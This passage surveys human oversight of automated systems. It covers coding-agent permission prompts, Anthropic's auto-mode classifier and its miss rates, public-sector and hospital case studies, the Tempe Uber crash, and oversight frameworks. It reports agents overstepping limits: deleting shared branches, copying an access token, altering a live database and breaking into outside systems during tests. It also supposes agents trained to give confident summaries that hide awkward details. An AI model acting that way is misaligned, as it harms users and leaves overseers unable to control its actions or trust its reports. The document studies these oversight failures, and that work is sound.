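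Reviewing an agent's finished code doesn't make up for approving its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so even a careful reviewer could miss it.

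In a survey, developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relied on self-reports, and its participants weren't a representative sample.

*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the usage data as more nuanced than the claim that "nobody reviews anything". That seems right, because experienced users appear to supervise the direction of the work, though the evidence that they also supervise individual commands is weak.

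### The automated check

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most approval decisions to a second AI model. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. The second model checks most other actions, including bash commands that no narrow allow-rule covers.

The model that reviews the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the model to approve an action. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again with more careful reasoning.

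When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a form of deferral, although it depends on the number of blocks and not on how serious each one is.

In Anthropic's tests from March, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

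In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. It can be hard to tell what a user has agreed to. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a project. The agent issued a command to delete matching branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

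### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

For the experiment it published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, called a seeded error, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

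Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other had missed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
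| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the two, so that either a refusal or a block was enough to stop a command, would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's results didn't change with session length.

Fatigue seems to explain this decline, but only part of the overall result, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands or seen much reason to study them. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, some of the decline could also reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

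### How far the results reach

The experiment compared the check with testers working on code that wasn't theirs. They didn't risk losing their own data if they approved the deletion of a database, whereas a developer working on her own company's system has a strong reason to check carefully. But the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

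To match the check, developers working on their own projects would still have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Higher stakes probably don't make that much difference for the average user, given how many users switch the prompts off, but they might for someone who reads every command. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who carefully approves each action.

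The experiment may also have favoured the check by using clearly dangerous commands. Real requests are often ambiguous, as with the old branches. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the check missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported. Counting the dangerous commands stopped also does not measure false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is reassuring, but it came from Anthropic's own employees.

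Anthropic's experiment found that permission prompts work badly. The company has a commercial interest in that result, though this doesn't make the experiment wrong. It sells Claude Code and wants to remove prompts because they hold back the long, unattended tasks it wants customers to run. It says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (finished sets of changes submitted for review).

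Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by a researcher named Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, others relied on automated review, and others wrote policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either other method, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. People therefore seem to let a good deal of overreach through outside Anthropic's study too, and writing the rules beforehand may not solve the problem.

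Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence. It covered only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

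These percentages depend on how many sessions the systems flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would look safer in the flagged sample even though slightly more of its sessions caused harm. Auto mode may well be safer, but comparing the two modes would require the share of all sessions in each that caused harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits.

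Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that asking people to approve actions every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on anyone judging each command correctly.

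### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In a 22 October update, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on those three plans. It promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

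Anthropic changed Claude Code to fit how people used it, so it no longer relies on someone reading every command. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, so a user who had exempted every Python command now gets more checking than before. A user who used to read every prompt gets less human review unless she changes the setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

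The companies that build agents also deploy them, and they too have misjudged the conditions of use. Auto mode is the default for all of Anthropic's internal Claude Code work. In Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour, one agent copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another tried to alter a live database. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their own tests had broken into outside organisations' systems. The companies had relied on limits around the tests, and those limits failed. A permission prompt offers little protection in such tests if nobody is there to answer it, so safety depends on the limits.

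### Redesigning agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that repeated prompts lead people to stop paying attention, but draw a different conclusion. They argue that developers should redesign agents to support the people who oversee them, giving those people's needs as much weight as the agents' capabilities.

Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person gets less practice at it and knows less about the current situation, but must still step in when something unusual happens. A programmer who lets an agent write most of her code may gradually lose the skill she needs to spot its mistakes.

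Auto mode could produce this problem in a new form. The user may see no permission prompts for hours, until the check blocks three actions in a row and Claude Code asks her what to do. These cases are likely to be difficult, and she may not know how the agent arrived at them. But she'll also see far fewer prompts, so she may give each one more attention. The August experiment didn't test how well people handle these cases.

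Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that give confident summaries and leave out awkward details, making mistakes harder for the next users to see. The paper doesn't show this happening in a particular product.

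Some proposed remedies change when and how the agent asks for approval. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, or require explicit verification only before consequential steps. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At important moments, the software might ask them what assumption their approval depends on, which is harder to answer by reflex than a yes-or-no prompt.

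Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate staff and have programmers regularly work without AI. They could have someone who doesn't benefit from the result approve each action. A large bank could probably afford that for changes to its payment system, but a programmer working alone has nobody else to ask.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise throughout a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but argue that explanations can mislead and that no screen design can remove the exhaustion of a long session. They reject the idea that better-behaved models will soon make oversight unnecessary, because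 it relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. They also concede that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

They recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement, to save people's attention for the rest. Auto mode goes further by also using a model to judge whether the user consented to an action. Most of the errors Anthropic examined were in this judgement, which depends on what the user meant. Only the user knows that, so there is a good case for asking her when consent is unclear and the action can't be undone.

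The evidence for the wider programme is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues take many of their remedies from research on other kinds of automation and add some new ones, but they don't test them together on coding agents. Anthropic didn't test them either, since its experiment compared auto mode only with ordinary prompts. A fairer comparison would include redesigned prompts and count both the legitimate actions people refused and the dangerous ones they approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. One screen linked the request to the agent's earlier steps and showed their combined consequences. This could matter when each action looks harmless alone, as when an agent reads a customer list and later uploads a file to a public website.

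Prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its effects spread, according to the Social Science Research Council's introduction to *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Developers seem to want agents that make this easier. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. For instance, if an agent works on a copy of a database, its user has time to find a mistake after approving it.

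## Why use departs from design

People in the five deployments departed from the design in opposite directions. Polish advisers and Claude Code users accepted nearly everything, while bail judges rejected many recommendations and hospital staff left many sepsis alerts unanswered. Automation bias could explain the acceptance but not the rejections or the unanswered alerts.

Effort explains more of the pattern. Accepting a profile, approving a command or ignoring an alert was usually the quickest way to keep working. Bail judges needed about as much effort to follow a recommendation as to reject it, and they often did both. Allegheny County's supervisors are an exception. They often overrode the mandatory screen-in label, even though this took extra work. They could compare the score with a new report, which gave them grounds to disagree.

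### Seven causes

The table sorts the evidence by cause. A dash means that there is little or no evidence of that cause.

| Cause | Welfare offices | Allegheny County | Courts | Hospitals and clinics | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed conditions that did not hold | Advisers would have time for interviews | The tool would receive complete records | Kentucky judges would keep to the default | Clinics could take clear photographs | Users would read every command |
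| Prediction that did not match the decision | Profiles had no proven link to need | Two-year forecast, immediate danger | Risk of reoffending, fair punishment | Alerts could follow the doctor's own suspicion | – |
| Workload and targets | 234 people per adviser | Monthly reviews of overrides | Hearings under five minutes | About eight alerts per true case | Up to hundreds of prompts a day |
| Authority only on paper | Advisers feared their supervisors | Some pressure to agree | – | Thai nurses could not overrule a rejection | – |
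| Knowledge of limits kept from users | Legal doubts about averaging stayed in the department | County withheld model details | – | Few TREWS users understood the model | Prompts gave only the raw command |
| Habits that changed with experience | Some offices made no overrides | Newer screeners stayed closer to the score | Kentucky judges returned to old practice | Staff learned to dismiss alerts | Users switched prompts off |
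| Reuse for a new purpose | Yearly tax data, fortnightly debts | – | Corrections tool, sentencing | Alerts helped nurses rank patients | One approval covered later commands |

Designers have to specify a system's conditions of use before anyone uses it. When those conditions don't hold, it matters a lot whether the operator can tell. Google's eye-screening system rejected poor photographs, so nurses knew there was a problem. Allegheny's tool could treat a missing record as a clean one without showing anything unusual on the screen. The EDPS argues that a system needs safeguards that stop it from running outside its limits, even if operators know those limits.

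Even an accurate prediction may not answer the question an operator has to decide. The operator then has to work out, often without guidance, how relevant the prediction is to the decision, as Allegheny's staff did with the two-year forecast. Checking the prediction more carefully doesn't help the operator judge its relevance.

A heavy workload leaves staff without time to check decisions. It often comes with targets, which remove their reason to check even when they have time. The EDPS describes Robodebt staff who could in theory override a debt notice, but whose managers put the volume of notices ahead of accuracy. Hiring more people would have given each of them more time, but managers would still have rewarded volume.

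Operators have no real authority to override a system if the consequences for them are too severe. They can blame the system if they follow a wrong output, but they have to answer alone for rejecting a correct one. The EDPS notes that fear of blame can deter overrides, and that some local managers in Poland discouraged or even prohibited them. The same fear can also encourage overrides, as when a bail judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing.

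Users also need to know where a system is likely to go wrong. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI model, the user's understanding and reality. When the user's understanding doesn't match the model, the user has difficulty detecting its mistakes. A technical explanation may not help, because what makes sense to a data scientist may mean little to a caseworker. A user who understands the model can also still be wrong about reality, such as a judge who mistakenly thinks a missing telephone number is a reliable sign of risk.

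People come to check outputs less carefully because most outputs are acceptable. Each time a programmer approves a command and nothing goes wrong, she has slightly more reason to approve the next one without reading it. Approving without reading saves time on routine commands but makes her less likely to notice a rare dangerous one.

When an organisation reuses a system or its data, as Robodebt did with yearly tax totals, the original checks may no longer be enough. In the 2016 Wisconsin sentencing case, the court noted that the risk tool's developers had intended it to help corrections staff decide on treatment, supervision and parole. Reuse can also be harmless, and there is no evidence that emergency nurses hurt anyone by using TREWS alerts to rank patients.

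### Five theories and what each predicts

Several theories explain why use departs from design, but they disagree about whether the difference is a fault. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes "work-as-imagined", people's assumptions about how work should be done, from "work-as-done". He argues that the two never match perfectly because any plan for work assumes certain working conditions, which rarely stay stable. People can quickly correct a plan for their own work, but they get much less feedback on plans for work that others will do at another time and place.

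If Hollnagel is right, the gap between design and use should be smaller where designers are close to the work. The hospital cases fit this, since Duke's team built Sepsis Watch for its own staff, while Google's developers had to learn about Thai clinics through fieldwork. Anthropic is a counterexample. Its own engineers use Claude Code, yet its original prompts depended on users reading them more carefully than most did.

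His more distinctive prediction is that people also depart from plans when work goes well. Organisations often miss these departures because they investigate everyday work only after a failure. The bail study supports his prediction, as the stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often.

Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, starts with what people repeatedly do with a technology. She calls the patterns of use they create and reinforce in this way "technologies-in-practice". Colleagues who share training and experience tend to develop similar patterns, so two offices with identical software may use it quite differently. This could explain why overrides varied so much between Polish offices.

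Orlikowski also predicts that early habits will last. In her research with Tyre, patterns of use set quickly and resisted change, even though the technology kept causing problems. Pressure to be productive, a lack of technical support and users' preference for predictability contributed. If the same happens with decision systems, giving staff more time a year after launch may achieve less than giving it at the start. Orlikowski accepts that habits can change later, for example when people attend training, move to another job or improvise a better method.

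Heeks, in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, blames failure on too large a gap between a project's design and local reality. His method compares the two on seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money. Unlike the other theories, this one lets an organisation rate its risk before launch, because a larger overall gap means a higher risk of failure. Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, applied the method midway through the introduction of a land-records system in an Ethiopian city.

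One drawback of Heeks's theory is that an overall rating can hide a single fatal gap. Robodebt raised debts on a large scale, as its designers intended, but had no proper legal basis. Sepsis Watch poses the opposite problem for the theory, because a large gap helped keep the system running. Its nurses did far more than their formal role of passing on information. This fits better with Hollnagel's view that such differences are a source of information about the work.

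Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. They describe five traps:

- Framing: leaving the people who act on the outputs out of the analysis.
- Portability: moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions don't hold.
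- Formalism: reducing a contested idea, such as fairness, to a formula.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how the tool changes the organisation around it.
- Solutionism: assuming that the answer must involve technology.

This theory predicts failures that better working conditions cannot fix, such as the Polish formula reducing a jobseeker's needs to three profiles. It also predicts that a tool can work well in one place and badly in another, even with equally careful staff, as when two hospitals need different sepsis thresholds.

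In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these tasks is watching for rare faults, but research had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over at short notice is also hard, because operators need time to learn what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to find out.

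Bainbridge predicted that oversight becomes harder as a system becomes more reliable, because operators get less practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in training. She also reported concern that the people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills from manual work that their successors would never learn. Allegheny's newer screeners may be an example, since their decisions were closer to the score than those of senior colleagues. The theory applies less well to bail judges, who still decide every case themselves and so get plenty of practice.

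### The EDPS's twelve assumptions as a checklist

The theories explain gaps between design and use in general terms. An organisation checking its own system can start with the twelve mistaken assumptions the EDPS describes, though the cited evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Mistaken assumption | Main example | Evidence cited for the example |
|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 | Press report of one accident |
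| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker | Press account, partly of a regulator's concerns |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists reading mammograms | Controlled experiment |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Durham police's reoffending tool | Press report |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Ofqual's exam grades | Press report of one case |
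| People and machines work better together | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Press report on an official investigation |
| Operators have a working way to override | Polish profiling | Article on one system |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians choosing antidepressants | Controlled experiment |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM Watson for Oncology | A post on the blogging site Medium |
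| Operators know what to do | A Basque domestic-violence tool | Academic study of one system |
| Operators are able to do it | A fatal Uber crash in 2018 | Press account of one accident |
| Operators intend to reduce harm | Robodebt | Academic teaching case |

The two controlled experiments are the strongest evidence in the table. In one, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. In the other, 220 clinicians chose treatments for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. The experiments show that wrong recommendations can mislead people, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary practice.

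The evidence on explanations is also mixed. The EDPS cites one study suggesting that good explanations can reduce automation bias and another finding that they can increase reliance on the system. An organisation therefore can't assume that its explanations will have either effect.

A design assumption may be wrong even if the example used against it is weak. The Uber driver was watching a television show on her phone, which is little evidence of how other people behave, but the vigilance research Bainbridge cites gives a broader reason to doubt that people can monitor for long periods. The bail study is a more thorough test than two air crashes of the claim that people and machines work better together. For the claim about intentions, the European Commission's experiments with 1,400 professionals are better evidence than Robodebt, where an online system had taken over most of the officers'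 work.

Two examples give little support to the points they are meant to illustrate. The Babylon case is mainly about wrong medical advice, not a failure to hand cases to a person. The Watson example includes a serious claim that some patients received potentially harmful treatment, and a blog post is a poor source for that claim.

An organisation can use the list as a checklist by asking for evidence on each item. On overrides, for example, it might ask who changed an output last month and what happened to them afterwards. The list has no separate items for habits that develop over time or for reuse, so the organisation would need to add questions about both. The list also omits the opposite mistake of assuming that staff who depart from the design must be wrong.

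### Repair and neglect

Skilled staff sometimes depart from the design to fix problems, as the Duke nurses did when they worked to get doctors to listen and the Allegheny staff did when they resisted faulty scores. Making them follow the design would probably have done harm.

Hollnagel opposes both forcing work to match the plan and simply rewriting the plan to match current practice, since practice will change again. He recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise compare expected and actual work without insisting that either is right. Bainbridge points out that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so employers depend on operators to fill the gaps, which is a practical reason to leave operators some freedom.

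It is difficult to decide which limits are acceptable. Most of the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm presumably thought they were improving on it, so good intentions don't guarantee that a departure from design is an improvement. Some departures aren't well-intentioned. Lessa and colleagues report that public servants sometimes bypassed the Ethiopian land-records system for personal gain.

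A repair should happen more often when the output is wrong than when it is right:

*Selectivity = override rate for wrong outputs − override rate for right outputs*

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and each office overrides 100. Office A overrides 60 wrong outputs and 40 right ones. That is 60% of the wrong outputs and about 4% of the right ones, so its selectivity is about 56 percentage points. Office B overrides 10 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, or 10% of each group, so its selectivity is zero. If every override turns a wrong output into a right one or a right output into a wrong one, office A reduces errors from 100 to 80, while office B increases them to 180 with the same overall override rate.

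Even selective overrides can do harm if the system is accurate enough. Suppose a better version gets 20 of the 1,000 outputs wrong and office A keeps the same override rates. The office corrects 12 errors but introduces about 44, so total errors rise from 20 to 52. The same arithmetic may help explain why overrides did more good in Allegheny than in the bail courts.

Neglect can take the form of accepting outputs or rejecting them. A programmer who approves a command unread and a nurse who dismisses an alert unread have both skipped the check. To tell neglect from repair when nobody knows which outputs were wrong, an organisation can ask three questions:

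- Did the person have relevant information that the system lacked, and use it?
- Would they have done the same with more time?
- Who benefited?

The Polish adviser who ticked "too much competition" for a homeless jobseeker would probably have done so even in a long interview, because homelessness wasn't on the list. The adviser seems to have been making up for the missing option. Letting a doubtful profile stand because a correction would take too long looks more like neglect, though the office that set the workload shares responsibility for it.

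No single source of information will answer these questions. Logs record overrides but not informal workarounds, and people may describe their own conduct inaccurately, as one Allegheny screener did. A review quoted in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found that different methods of detecting safety problems in healthcare detect largely different problems, and it recommends combining them.

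Some systems also lack a standard for judging departures. In Poland, for example, an auditor could find that an interview was too short to support any judgement, but would struggle to show that an adviser's override had improved on the formula.

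## Frameworks that assign roles to people and machines

Designers can decide in advance which parts of a task belong to the machine and which to a person, even though they can't foresee everything staff will do with a system. The best-known way to describe that division is a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

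| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
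| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. A single number is too crude for a tool that does several things, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rate automation separately at four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Duke's Sepsis Watch rates high on gathering because it collects data from patients' records by itself, although staff still draw the blood and take the measurements. It also rates high on analysis because the model estimates the risk, but low on choosing because the nurse and doctor decide how to respond. It is at level 1 for the last stage because only staff can give the treatment.

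The three researchers suggest choosing a level of automation for each stage by its likely effects on people, such as their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. On these criteria, a hospital might accept heavy automation of the analysis but not of the treatment decision.

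*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator" who directs the work and asks the agent for help. A "collaborator" shares the planning and work with the agent, and a "consultant" gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. An "approver" steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something risky. At the highest level, an "observer" can watch and press an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask for help often. They also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may run.

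Claude Code's auto mode comes close to the approver level, since the software returns to the user after repeated blocks. The common objection to levels is that they describe who acts but not whether that person can act well. A user who reads each request has the same role and level as one who approves requests without reading them. Similarly, Sepsis Watch's ratings would stay the same if the hospital replaced its specialist nurses with people doctors wouldn't listen to.

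### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself along a mapped route. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was on the loop, instructed to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The times in the table come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

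| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision; holds back braking | Looking down |
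| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore often treated her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane.

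By the time the system detected the danger, avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber allowed it to apply. In such cases it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. No alert sounded when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided. After the delay, the system still couldn't prevent the crash, Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

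Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

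It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber rarely checked the camera recordings that could have shown what operators were doing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while its rival Cruise used two. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

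The description "the car drove and a person supervised" is accurate but shows none of these problems. It also omits a change in the division of work. For one second in the emergency, the system neither acted nor offered help, which is effectively level 1 on the ten-level scale. The operator suddenly had the whole job, with no signal from the car that this had happened.

Elish, who studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although she had limited control over it, and this protects the technology and its makers.

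The Tempe operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the case as an example of scapegoating. The operator's own failure was serious, so the case is not purely scapegoating, but Uber had chosen the braking delay and the use of a single operator, and convicting her could not correct either choice. Uber's reviews after the crash did more to make later tests safer. The company phased out the delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

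### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start with what a person needs to reduce a risk. They argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The examples in the table come from the cases already described.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | Ofqual's advisers could not change how the algorithm was applied |
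| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and what to do | Claude Code's prompts showed only a raw command |
| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | A tired reviewer cannot keep her attention on the task |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | Hiring staff put their company's interests ahead of fairness |

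Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, on this account. The researchers therefore summarise their view as:

*Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions*

This also clarifies the moral crumple zone, in which a person who lacked power, knowledge or self-control may take the blame for a failure that was not fully their responsibility.

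How fully a person must meet each condition depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how fully each condition must be met.

The Tempe operator had causal power, since she could take over at once by braking or steering. Her epistemic access was incomplete because, although she could have seen the road, she couldn't have known that the system had detected something and was suppressing braking.

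It is harder to say whether she lacked self-control or fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues call it a lack of self-control when monitoring is so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off. Choosing to watch a television show looks more like a problem of intention. Sterz and colleagues accept that carelessness learned from a reliable system could count as either. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shorter shifts might help with drifting attention, while checking the camera recordings would do more to reduce phone use.

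The framework also lists 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer. Five concern the system's technical design, and these affect only causal power or epistemic access. Self-control and intentions depend on personal and workplace factors such as training, exhaustion, job design and conflicting roles. If that is right, a provider can't deliver effective oversight through software alone, and the deployer has to supply the rest.

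*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines workshops with research on job design, gives the interface a larger role. It suggests that software that makes oversight motivating and satisfying could encourage the right intentions, although it can't stop someone who means harm. That effect is plausible for a bored operator, but less so for one whose bonus depends on clearing cases quickly.

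Some factors can both help and hinder oversight. People who have to account for their decisions may pay closer attention, but they may also avoid overriding a system if every override requires a report, as Polish advisers did. Decision support can give an overseer more knowledge without giving her more power. *Don't blame me* therefore advises designers to give overseers a meaningful choice as well as information, at least where oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes and not just to improve performance.

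The four conditions are easier to apply after a failure than before one. The weaker bail judges could overrule the algorithm and presumably wanted to make good decisions. They arguably lacked epistemic access, because they misjudged which facts predicted misconduct. But nobody could have known this from their authority, training or workload, and researchers found it only by comparing outcomes.

### Layers of oversight

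No single person can catch every kind of error, even one who fully meets the four conditions. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe oversight as a structure that may involve several people. Their framework separates a task layer, where the work happens, from an oversight layer, where people watch the work and intervene. Each layer has its own task, people, technology and organisation, though one person can belong to both. In one example, the task layer includes a tool for detecting bleeding in brain scans and the radiologists who use it, while the oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses.

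The oversight layer usually divides into at least three:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects a report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining the model or reorganising the work.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties.

These layers help show why a careful operator may not be enough. Allegheny's screeners protected some families from wrong scores, but someone else had to repair the database queries that caused the errors. A Polish adviser could change a jobseeker's profile but had no say over the boundaries between profiles.

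Overseers in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A radiologist might see that the tool has missed a bleed, judge that the patient is at risk, decide to override the tool, and correct the report. If a clinical safety officer finds the same mistake in many scans, a hospital committee could restrict the tool to certain patients. Each intervention changes what overseers see next, so the cycle begins again. Overseers who can't fix a problem in their own layer can pass it to another.

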